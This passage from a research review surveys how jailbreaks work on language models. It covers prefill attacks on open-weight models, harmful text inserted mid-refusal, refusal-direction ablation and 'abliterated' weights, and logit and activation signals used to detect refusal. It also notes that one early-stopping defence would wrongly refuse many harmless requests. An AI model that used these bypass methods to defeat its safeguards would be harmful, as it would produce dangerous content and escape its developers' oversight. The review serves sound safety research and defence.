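The model was still easy to divert after that extra training on ordinary refusals. This fits the missing-examples explanation of why alignment is shallow, although a much longer training run might have made a difference.

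As k grows, the longer piece of a harmful answer commits the response more firmly to complying and also supplies more content, such as an outline that the model only has to fill in. Giving the base model the same k tokens would help interpret the result. If the base model continued harmfully no more often than the aligned one, safety training would have no measurable effect left at that point. If it did so more often, the gap would show how much protection remained.

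### A larger test on newer models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports a much larger evaluation from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI. The researchers tested 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from six providers. The main test set contained 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

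Each strategy had five variants per request, which gave 115 attempts for each one. A response counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as harmful. One judge used a scale of how much practical help the response gave. The judges received the request and the model's continuation but not the fixed opening, so harmful wording in the opening could not produce a success by itself. One judge was a version of GPT-OSS and the other a version of Qwen3. Both model families were also being tested, so the judges may have been more accurate on some models' responses than on others'.

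The baseline was 115 ordinary queries per request with no fixed opening. A baseline of this kind is necessary because repetition makes rare events likely. If each attempt independently yields a harmful response with probability p, the probability of at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 5% in five attempts and 69% in 115. Under ordinary repeated queries, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. If all requests were equally likely to get a harmful response, a rate of 1.5% per query would be enough to produce that figure.

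The most effective strategy and its five variants had a success rate of 74% against GLM-4.7 and over 90% against DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When Struppek and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the 115 attempts worked, the success rates for nearly all the models were close to 100%. Repetition cannot explain the results for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, because they had the highest refusal rates at baseline. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models often failed to refuse even at baseline, so prefilling explains less of their final success rates.

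The 115-attempt score is also sensitive to mistakes by the judges. If the two judges together passed one harmless response in a hundred, a model that never produced harmful text would still score 69%. The baseline results suggest that such mistakes are rare on plain refusals, but a prefilled response may be vague or partly incoherent, which makes it harder to judge. The score for five attempts at one strategy is less affected by these mistakes.

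Averaged over six recent models, the success rates of individual strategies ranged from under 20% to 74%. The text that an opening makes likely next therefore matters too, as it did for the two apologies given to base Llama-2. If displacing the usual refusal were enough, all the strategies should have worked about equally well.

Some reasoning models were more robust. On the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, the best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and all 23 together reached 75%. On GPT-OSS-120B, all the strategies together reached only 25% when the fixed text came at the start of the model's reasoning. After that text, the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the strategies together reached at least 99%. Reasoning apparently lets the model reassess the request after a misleading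 start. This protection was limited, however, since text written specifically for each model succeeded on 92.2% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

In most of the other reasoning models, successful attacks produced harmful content almost entirely within the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or working code. When a refusal followed, the model had switched from complying to refusing at the start of the final answer, which doesn't fit the idea that a model simply continues as it began. The switch would make sense if training had tied refusal to the place where an answer normally starts.

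Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were less robust. But this comparison used the 115-attempt score, which is close to 100% for most models, so any differences would be hard to see. Comparing single attempts could still show an effect of size.

Struppek and colleagues also tested whether prefilling harms performance on harmless problems. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When it had to skip its reasoning, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all the strategies. It fell by only 4.8 points with the text written specifically for that model, which left the reasoning in place. The Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning and lost little or no accuracy under most strategies. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the reasoning,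 and a fixed opening by itself seems to lower accuracy only slightly.

"Abliterated" models have had their weights edited to remove refusal, an approach that builds on Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction. In a further comparison, with no prefilling and five attempts per request, the abliterated version of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful responses to 78.2% of requests, that of Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and that of GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. Prefilling achieved roughly the same rates with all its strategies combined.

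The quality of the responses differed more. Struppek and colleagues took the best prefilled response and the best abliterated response to each request, and used GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled response in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated response in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The comparison favoured prefilling, which had many more attempts to choose from, so the GPT-OSS result is less convincing and the Qwen3-Next results are more so. In the Qwen3-Next models, some tendency to hold back may remain after a fixed opening and disappear only when someone changes the model itself. The opening might also have made the responses worse for reasons unrelated to safety.

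### Harmful text late in a refusal

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the start of the response is special. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short span from a harmful answer, and had the model continue from there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate was above 75% and generally rose with the length of the span. Even ten tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In a refusal of 325 tokens, like the one Qi and colleagues quote, more than 98% of random insertions would come after the first five tokens.

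The first tokens alone cannot explain why late insertions can succeed. If a refusal opening were enough to keep a response safe, late insertions would fail. In the experiments on base models, a refusal opening did prevent most harmful answers, but nothing disturbed those responses after they had begun.

The results are still consistent with a more careful version of the shallow-alignment explanation, in which safety training made refusal the likely opening but did little to change how the model continues harmful text. If so, a harmful span should work about as well late in a refusal as at the start of the response, and the first row of the table below shows that it does. In ordinary use, the first tokens matter because they usually set the direction of the response and nothing later changes it.

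The table gives attack success rates for three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a different kind of further training, when the harmful span was 25 or 100 tokens long.

| Further training | Random position, 25 tokens | Random position, 100 tokens | Start of response, 25 tokens | Start of response, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
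| Refusals after a harmful span at a random position | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings lowered the success rate of a late 25-token insertion from 76.6% to 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues say this training transfers poorly to late insertions, which is a little harsh given that drop. But the remaining rate is almost five times the rate at the start of the response, so part of what the model learned was tied to position. Training at random positions transferred much better and protected the start almost as well as training on openings did.

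The lower rate in the third row also indicates that the judge was scoring what the model wrote, and not just reacting to the inserted text, which is itself harmful. If the judge had reacted only to the insertions, the rate would have stayed high after training, because insertions of the same kind were still there.

An ordinary user cannot insert text into the middle of a response, so late insertion is relevant to prompt jailbreaks only if a prompt can lead the model to produce similar text itself after it has begun to refuse. Jailbreak B in the two-step example worked this way.

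### What "success" measures

These experiments mostly report whether a judge considered the response harmful. Other studies check whether the model refused or whether its answer is correct. The three measures can give different results for the same response.

| Response to a harmful request | Contains no refusal | Judged harmful | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
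| Plausible but wrong instructions | Yes | Usually | No |
| Rambling or off-topic text | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful reasoning, then a refusal | No | Yes, if the judge reads the reasoning | Possibly |

Researchers have known about the gap between the first two measures for some time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automated evaluator that scores how much useful information a response gives, so empty answers score low. But a judge model may lack the knowledge needed to detect errors in a set of instructions. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful responses were correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. They expect most to be largely correct, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

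Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure accuracy without dangerous questions. They took biology and mathematics questions with known answers and made models refuse them. Some models received standing instructions to refuse the topic, and others received fine-tuning on refusals. For a third test, they reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which triggered a model's existing safety training. They then applied eight jailbreaks, none of which was prefilling, and measured two quantities. The success rate is the share of questions that get any answer other than a refusal. The jailbroken accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The jailbreak tax is the proportion of the original accuracy that is lost:

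tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it was taught to refuse. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was 93.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the loss did not come from teaching the model to refuse. The attacks with the highest taxes substantially reworded the instructions. An attack's success rate was not clearly related to its tax, so ranking attacks by success rate does little to show which one yields the most accurate answers.

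The definition has a weakness when an attack succeeds only sometimes, because the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, while the original accuracy covers all of them. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and the test has equal numbers of each, so its original accuracy is 70%. An attack that works only on the hard questions, without affecting the model's ability, would show an accuracy of 50% and a tax of 29%. Comparing accuracy on the same questions would remove this effect. The effect matters less when an attack nearly always succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded mathematics problems, and the largest fall in accuracy across the jailbreaks was 26%.

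Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much on Llama 3.1 405B as on the smaller versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion with stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five science benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with its maximum amount of reasoning lost only 7.7%.

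Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, so part of their loss came from not being able to read the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which reduces the measured loss. Even so, every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% under the jailbreaks without encoding, so the losses found on older models are a poor guide to current ones.

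The loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend as mathematics problems became harder, but harder problems do not necessarily need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

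Both studies concern jailbreaks that change the prompt, which can interfere with how the model understands the request. Fixing the opening of the response can reduce accuracy only after the model has read the request, for example by cutting off its reasoning. The FAR.AI results on harmless problems are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy could therefore help distinguish the two kinds of intervention even when their success rates are equal.

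### Which deployed models allow these experiments

In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic let developers supply the start of Claude's response, a practice called prefilling. Anthropic has since withdrawn the option from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefilling, and Claude Fable 5, released that June, returns an error if a developer tries it. Anthropic's migration guide lists the same restriction for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject non-default sampling settings. Code that uses prefilling or non-default sampling settings can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

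Access to the other controls varies. OpenAI documents a logit bias, but its *Create chat completion* reference page warns that parameter support can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Google expanded access to log-probabilities, then apparently restricted it again. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that developers using Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service could see these values, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message saying that the Gemini 3 Pro preview does not support them. Another developer, J_Kvt, reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them either, although the older Gemini 2.5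 Flash still does.

Outside researchers therefore cannot repeat the prefilling experiments on several leading closed models, and the evidence comes mainly from open-weight ones. Withdrawing access to prefilling removes a route of attack without changing the model. A closed model might continue a harmful opening as readily as an open one, but outsiders could not test this directly.

Closed models also have protections outside the network. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Fable 5 and on its responses as the model generates them, and never returns the model's raw reasoning. A user of such a service would gain little from harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, which Struppek and colleagues counted as a success. Anyone running an open-weight model sees all of its output and can always choose its opening words.

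### From a fixed opening to a prompt jailbreak

For many open-weight models, then, a suitable opening is sufficient to produce harmful text. Whether a prompt jailbreak succeeds by producing such an opening is harder to establish. Let h(o) be the probability that harmful text follows opening o when the prompt is the plain request. Prefilling measures this quantity. Let q(o) be the probability that the model chooses opening o when it reads the jailbreak prompt. If the jailbreak did nothing except change the opening, its success rate on that request would be

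Σₒ q(o) · h(o)

This is a weighted average of the values of h, so it cannot be higher than the largest of them. A jailbreak that succeeds more often than the best possible fixed opening must therefore also change what the model writes after the opening.

In practice, this test can seldom rule anything out. For many of the models in the FAR.AI evaluation, the best strategy already succeeded on over 90% of requests, so a jailbreak could hardly do better. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy succeeded on only 32%, but the test could still mislead. A prompt jailbreak that worked on 45% of requests under the same scoring would have seemed to need another explanation, yet text written for that model reached 54.8%. Nobody can try every possible opening, so the highest rate found so far is only a lower limit on what a fixed opening can do.

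A jailbreak could reach a success rate below the limit by changing the opening, the continuation or both, so such a rate doesn't distinguish these cases either. Distinguishing them requires q(o), which anyone with access to the logits can read without changing the output.

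## Reading the output probabilities without changing them

The probability of an opening, q(o), is simple to calculate in principle because it is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens. But there are far too many possible openings to go through one by one, so researchers use summaries. Some judge the response from its first token, and others compare the logits of words typical of compliance with those of words typical of refusal. Neither method changes the response, so both can be used on a real jailbreak while it is happening. However, both give only correlations, so researchers can link certain probabilities to successful attacks but cannot establish that an attack would have failed without them.

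### Judging refusal by the first token

The first-token proxy judges whether a model refused from the first token of its response alone. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested it on open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses with the same token. Qwen3-8B began 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other responses with one of two tokens.

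The proxy is less reliable than these figures suggest. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the most common of these begin with the token they were testing, so their method guarantees some of the agreement. Refusals were also rare, with Qwen3-8B refusing only 375 times in more than 29,000 responses. About 354 of those refusals opened with a proxy token, but so did about 230 (0.8%) of the other responses, so only about 60% of the responses with such an opening were refusals. For Llama, the share was about 87%.

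In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by using a panel of three judge models to identify refusals. Across seven models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, a list of known refusal openings missed 715 of 8,512 refusals, or 8.4%. The share was 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the missed responses deflected the request, objected to it without explicitly declining, or refused in words not on the list.

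Under greedy decoding, only 31 of the 8,512 refusals began by complying and then declined, usually about 22 tokens in. The wording of refusals becomes less predictable at higher temperatures. Among Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests, the share with a standard opening fell from 75.8% at temperature 1 to 51.1% at temperature 2.

The opposite change, from refusing to complying, matters more for jailbreaks. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses the first-token proxy in a method that edits a jailbroken model's activations until the model refuses again, and describes two cases in which the proxy fails. In both, the first token looked like a refusal but the attack succeeded. In one case, the prompt led the model to write a refusal and then a second answer that complied, which is a real instance of Jailbreak B from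 the two-step example. In the other, the prompt dictated how the response had to begin, and the required first token was also the one with which the model usually began its refusals.

To find out how often this might happen, Kumar and Ahuja compared the response to each refused request with the response to a successful jailbreak of the same request. Both responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and in 82 of 1,504 pairs on Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). Most of these pairs came from a few types of attack, so a researcher can largely predict where the proxy will fail. In the other pairs the first word changed, as it would under Jailbreak A. But rewriting a prompt can change the first word for reasons unrelated to refusal, for example because the answer is now a story.

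Instructions about format can have a large effect on the first token. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice questions that it usually refused to answer in open-ended form, and told it to reply with a single letter. The probability of the refusal token fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05, even though the instruction didn't disguise the subject. The model usually gave the correct letter, so it really had stopped refusing.

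A researcher can also detect refusals without choosing refusal tokens in advance. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) recorded the log-probabilities across the vocabulary for the first token of the response in about 3,000 conversations. They classified each conversation by the labels of the three conversations with the most similar log-probabilities. The F1 score for refusals, which is high only if the classifier catches most refusals and mislabels few other responses, was at least 0.987 on all seven models they tried. They had only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these were enough to reach that score. For the two reasoning models, they inserted an empty reasoning section and used the log-probabilities for the token after it.

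Requests with missing material, such as an instruction to translate a sentence the user had not supplied, also had first-token distributions close to those of refusals. The distribution therefore seems to indicate that the model is about to decline, whether or not the request is harmful. Kainan and Zychlinski used plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

Other papers use the output probabilities to detect jailbreaks. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, predict from the logits of one forward pass whether the output will be harmful, and report that partial logits from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are enough. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the probability of the most likely first token, which differs between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. A detector can work well by recognising only that a prompt is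 unusual, so its success does not explain why the jailbreak works.

### Following the margin through a response

Park and colleagues developed Temporal Logit Observability to record how a response unfolds after its first token. It uses two fixed lists of English phrases, 21 typical of compliance and 26 typical of refusal, which it splits into tokens. At each step t, it computes the compliance–refusal margin:

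S_t = (mean of the ten highest compliance logits) − (mean of the ten highest refusal logits)

Park and colleagues summarise the margin in three ways. The starting value S₀ comes from the logits at the end of the prompt. The generation mean is the average margin over all response tokens. The first crossing is the first step at which the margin is negative, which they interpret as the point where refusal becomes dominant.

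They treat S₀ as a measurement made before generation and S₁ as the first made during it. But the software picks the first response token from the logits at the end of the prompt, so the two values should be identical, and they do predict the outcome of an attack almost equally well on every model. The contrast between "before" and "during" is therefore a contrast between the first token and the response as a whole.

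Averaging logits also makes this margin harder to interpret than the two-token version in the first section. A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. The margin is therefore the logarithm of the compliance tokens' geometric mean probability divided by the refusal tokens', and a geometric mean is low when most of its values are low. Suppose a model gives one refusal token a probability of 0.9, nine others 0.000001 each, and ten compliance tokens 0.0001 each. The model will almost certainly refuse, because the refusal tokens total about 0.9 and the compliance tokens only 0.001. But the geometric means are about 0.000004 for refusal and 0.0001 for compliance, so the margin is about +3.2, which favours compliance.

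A model can thus have a positive margin and still be almost certain to refuse. This may explain why Park and colleagues found a positive average S₀ for every combination of model and attack they tested, including two in which the attack failed 95% of the time. On Mistral, the attack with the highest average S₀ (4.51) succeeded 5% of the time, and the one with the lowest (3.04) succeeded 80% of the time.

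### Calibration and the comparison of attacks

Because raw margins differ between models and prompt formats, Park and colleagues calibrate them against two reference groups. One consists of all the harmful requests under a given attack, and the other of harmless requests placed in the same attack format. The relative position of the successful attacks is

(mean for successes − mean for all harmful requests) / (mean for harmless requests − mean for all harmful requests)

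A value of 0 means the successes look like the average harmful request, and a value of 1 means they look like harmless requests.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 24 of 60 harmful requests. The generation mean averages +0.8 for the successes and −1.2 for the failures. The average over all 60 is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.4. If harmless requests in the same format average +1.6, the relative position is (0.8 + 0.4) / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

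Now suppose the attack succeeds on 54 requests and the averages for successes, failures and harmless requests stay the same. The average over all harmful requests rises to +0.6, and the relative position falls to 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2. It falls because the successes now make up most of the group the formula compares them with, even though they are no more like the failures than before. Park and colleagues acknowledge this effect and recommend the measure mainly for attacks with intermediate success rates.

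They calculated the relative position once for S₀ and once for the generation mean, so each combination of model and attack is a point on a plane. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three attacks: a conversation that leads up to the harmful request over several turns, an optimised suffix, and a template that embeds the request in fiction. Each of the 12 combinations had 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones in the same format. They used greedy decoding and classified the responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B.

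Attacks with nearly equal success rates often landed at different points. The fiction template succeeded on 55.0% of requests to Llama and 58.3% of those to Qwen, and the distance between the two points was 0.57 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.03). An interval above zero is not enough to show that the points differ, because a distance cannot be negative and random variation alone tends to make it positive. Park and colleagues did not test whether the distances between pairs were larger than chance would produce. Qwen's point was also not reliably different from the origin.

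The fiction template on Llama succeeded 55.0% of the time and the suffix on Mistral 56.7%, but the two were 1.01 apart. Part of this distance is an artefact, because on Mistral harmless requests with the suffix had a lower generation mean than harmful ones, which made the denominator negative and reversed the coordinate's sign. With a positive denominator of the same size, the distance would have been about 0.67.

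### A rule for stopping responses early

A test by Park and colleagues, which needs no calibration, gives clearer evidence that attacks with similar success rates follow different paths. Their rule stops a response if the margin has not become negative within the first five tokens, and replaces it with a standard refusal. The table gives the attack success rate before and after applying the rule.

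| Attack | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | 5.0% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 18.3% → 18.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 8.3% → 1.7% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 76.7% → 8.3% | 33.3% → 11.7% |
| Fiction template | 55.0% → 8.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 38.3% → 0.0% |

The rule stopped 28 of the 33 successful fiction attacks on Llama, but only 2 of the 34 successful suffix attacks on Mistral. The margin therefore stayed positive for five tokens in most of the Llama responses but almost none of the Mistral responses. The two attacks succeeded about equally often, but the early probabilities differed.

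Across all 12 combinations, the rule reduced the success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any model. The multi-turn attack and the suffix on Mistral account for 73 of the 94 successes that remained. In each of these responses, the margin became negative within five tokens, but the model went on to produce harmful text. If a negative margin really meant that refusal was dominant, refusal would have been dominant only briefly in these responses.

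The rule's false alarms suggest a less interesting explanation. The rule stops every response whose margin stays positive for five tokens, but it never stopped a response to a plain harmless request, so the margin must have become negative early in all of those responses too. A negative margin therefore cannot mean that the model is about to refuse. Once a sentence is under way, few words from either list are likely to come next, so the margin mostly compares tokens that the software will not pick, and its sign may depend mainly on grammar.

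The rule seems to detect an unusually long run of positive margins, which some attack formats produce whatever the request. It stopped 46.0% of the responses to harmless requests in an attack format. Park and colleagues reduced this to 12.6% by also requiring S₀ to be below a threshold, since harmless requests tend to have a higher S₀. But the stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original. On Mistral, it still stopped 44.4% of the harmless requests in an attack format. Either version would wrongly refuse many requests on a service where users often write fiction or paste in unusual text.

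### Does a jailbreak succeed exactly when the margin favours compliance?

If success depended only on the balance between compliance and refusal, the margin should be positive in every successful attack and negative in every failed one. Park and colleagues report the counts needed to test this for all 720 harmful requests.

| Generation mean | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
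| Above zero | 263 | 216 | 55% |
| Zero or below | 22 | 219 | 9% |

A positive mean is nearly necessary for success, since 92.3% of the successful attacks had one, but far from sufficient, since almost half of the failed attacks did too. Predicting the outcome from the sign alone would be right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for predicting that every attack fails. Of the 22 successes without a positive mean (bottom row), 12 came from the multi-turn attack on Qwen, which succeeded 24 times in total.

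The size of the margin is more informative than its sign. Park and colleagues measure how informative a score is by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average margin over the first five tokens has an AUC of 0.771, so the outcome is partly predictable long before the response is complete. Searching the response for refusal keywords has an AUC of 0.748.

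This AUC pools all 12 combinations, so it partly reflects differences between models and attacks. Within single combinations, the margin separated successes from failures with an average AUC of 0.717. The AUC ranged from 0.520, almost chance, for the multi-turn attack on Qwen to 0.964 for the suffix on Llama, where only five attacks succeeded.

Errors in judging success also limit any such test. GPT-4o agreed with Llama-Guard on 87.8% of the harmful requests, and another judge agreed on 84.3%. Two of the researchers labelled 240 responses by hand, many chosen because the automatic judges disagreed on them, and found 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. Neither "success" nor "failure" describes a partly compliant response well, so no margin could predict its label reliably.

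### Comparison with activations, and the limits of a word list

Park and colleagues also compared the margin with the models' activations. For each model, they computed a version of the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, and measured how far the activations pointed along it at each step. The margin should fall as the activations move towards refusal, so the two should be negatively correlated. Over the first few steps, the correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations.

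The agreement was strong only on Llama, where the correlations were between −0.70 and −0.79. On Mistral and Gemma, they ranged from −0.14 to −0.46. On Qwen, two of the three attacks gave positive correlations. The three results for each model share one direction and one vocabulary, so the 12 correlations, 10 of which were negative, are closer to four independent tests than to twelve. Because the direction came from harmful and harmless prompts, it may track the subject of the request as well as refusal.

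The activations predicted the outcome better than the margin did. Averaged over the four models, the AUC was 0.826 for the direction and 0.744 for the generation mean. The gap was largest on Mistral (0.905 versus 0.684), followed by Qwen (0.728 versus 0.551). The network therefore computes information about the outcome that the margin does not capture, at least when the margin is computed from these two lists.

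The lists are probably a weak point. Splitting phrases into tokens adds digits and common word fragments that have little to do with refusing or complying. Small changes to the lists made almost no difference on one set of Llama responses, but that set contained few successes. Park and colleagues also built new lists automatically from words more common in either successful or unsuccessful responses. Counting these words in finished responses gave an AUC of about 0.93 on the kind of attack or the model the words came from, but only about 0.65 on others. Most of the new words were about particular subjects, so they indicated a response's topic rather than whether the model was refusing.

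Using a fixed list of tokens also requires access to all their logits. When Park and colleagues simulated an API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, about 97% of the refusal tokens were missing, and the margin was almost unrelated to the true one. Kainan and Zychlinski could work with 20 tokens because their classifier uses whichever tokens are likely. Researchers could therefore detect plain refusals in closed models that return some log-probabilities, but they could not track Park and colleagues' margin through a response.

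### Refusal signals in diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate text in order, so nobody can tell whether the first tokens matter because they are generated first or because they open the response. Diffusion language models separate the order of generation from the order of the text. They start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the model computes probabilities for every position and the software fixes the tokens at some of them, so a token at the end of the response may be fixed before one at the beginning.

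In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a short complying phrase at different positions in the response before generation began. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 1.29% to 93.93% with the phrase at the very start and to 29.71% with it three quarters of the way through. On Dream-7B, the rate rose from 1.92% to 74.12% and 5.11% respectively. Fixing a phrase before generation can therefore matter even when the phrase appears late in the text, but its position matters more and accounts for nearly all of the effect on Dream.

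They also read the probabilities during ordinary generation, without fixing any tokens. As refusal tokens, they chose those that were more likely under the aligned model than under the base model on harmful requests. They counted a refusal signal if one of these tokens was the most likely candidate at any of the first 16 positions. The signal's persistence is the largest number of consecutive steps, before the software fixes a token, in which the total probability of the refusal tokens stays above a threshold.

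| Model and outcome | Runs with a refusal signal | Runs that fixed a refusal token | Mean persistence in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98.00% | 21.28 |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.10% | 7.41 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.00% | 4.86 |

Nearly all the unsafe runs contained a refusal signal at some point, but it lasted about a third as long as in the safe runs on LLaDA and about a quarter as long on Dream. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models often fail because a refusal signal appears but fades before the software acts on it.

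The method may count some signals that have nothing to do with refusal. Wang and colleagues removed tokens that were also common in answers to harmless requests, but those requests were all programming tasks. Words that are common in prose but rare in code could pass this filter, and a few of the remaining tokens are such words. The threshold for persistence is also low, at about 0.6% probability on LLaDA and 0.2% on Dream, so a signal can count as persistent even if refusal is never likely. The outcome itself may also cause some of the difference in persistence, because the count at a position ends when the software fixes a complying token there, however strong the refusal signal was.

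Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the decoding to fix a refusal token in place once the refusal signal has lasted three steps and clearly outweighs the compliance signal. On one set of requests, this reduced the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models from 8.63% to 6.71% on LLaDA and from 3.83% to 0.96% on Dream. Fading refusal signals could therefore account for most of the successful attacks on Dream. On LLaDA, more than three quarters of the successful attacks would still succeed, either because the refusal signal was too weak or brief to trigger the rule or because fixing one refusal token was not enough to turn the response into a refusal.

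## What the model's activations say about harm and refusal

In Park and colleagues' comparison, activations predicted the outcome of an attack better than the compliance–refusal margin did. Activations may also show whether a jailbroken model no longer represents a request as harmful, or still represents it as harmful but fails to refuse. Output probabilities alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

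### How to compute a direction and test it

The activation at one layer and one token position is a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that goes with refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

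r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction with length 1 is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to the harmless average turns it into the harmful one. The opposite test, directional ablation, removes whatever part of an activation x lies along the direction:

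x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the example, ablation turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12), so the average harmful instruction can no longer be told apart from the average harmless one. If refusal stops after ablation, it depended on something the direction carries. If adding r to harmless instructions causes refusal, the direction is also enough to produce it.

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token after the instruction (the fixed tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's). They kept the candidate that worked best on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, then tested it on new ones. In 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating the direction at all layers and positions greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless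 instructions.

Ablation barely changed most measures of general ability, and it did not remove every source of safe behaviour. Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the models' weights. The edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% without its default standing instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content, and 22.6% with them. The researchers suggest that the model had lost its refusal mechanism but could still follow instructions. Qwen 7B's standing instructions contain no such guidance, and its attack success rate was 74.8% without them and 79.2% with them.

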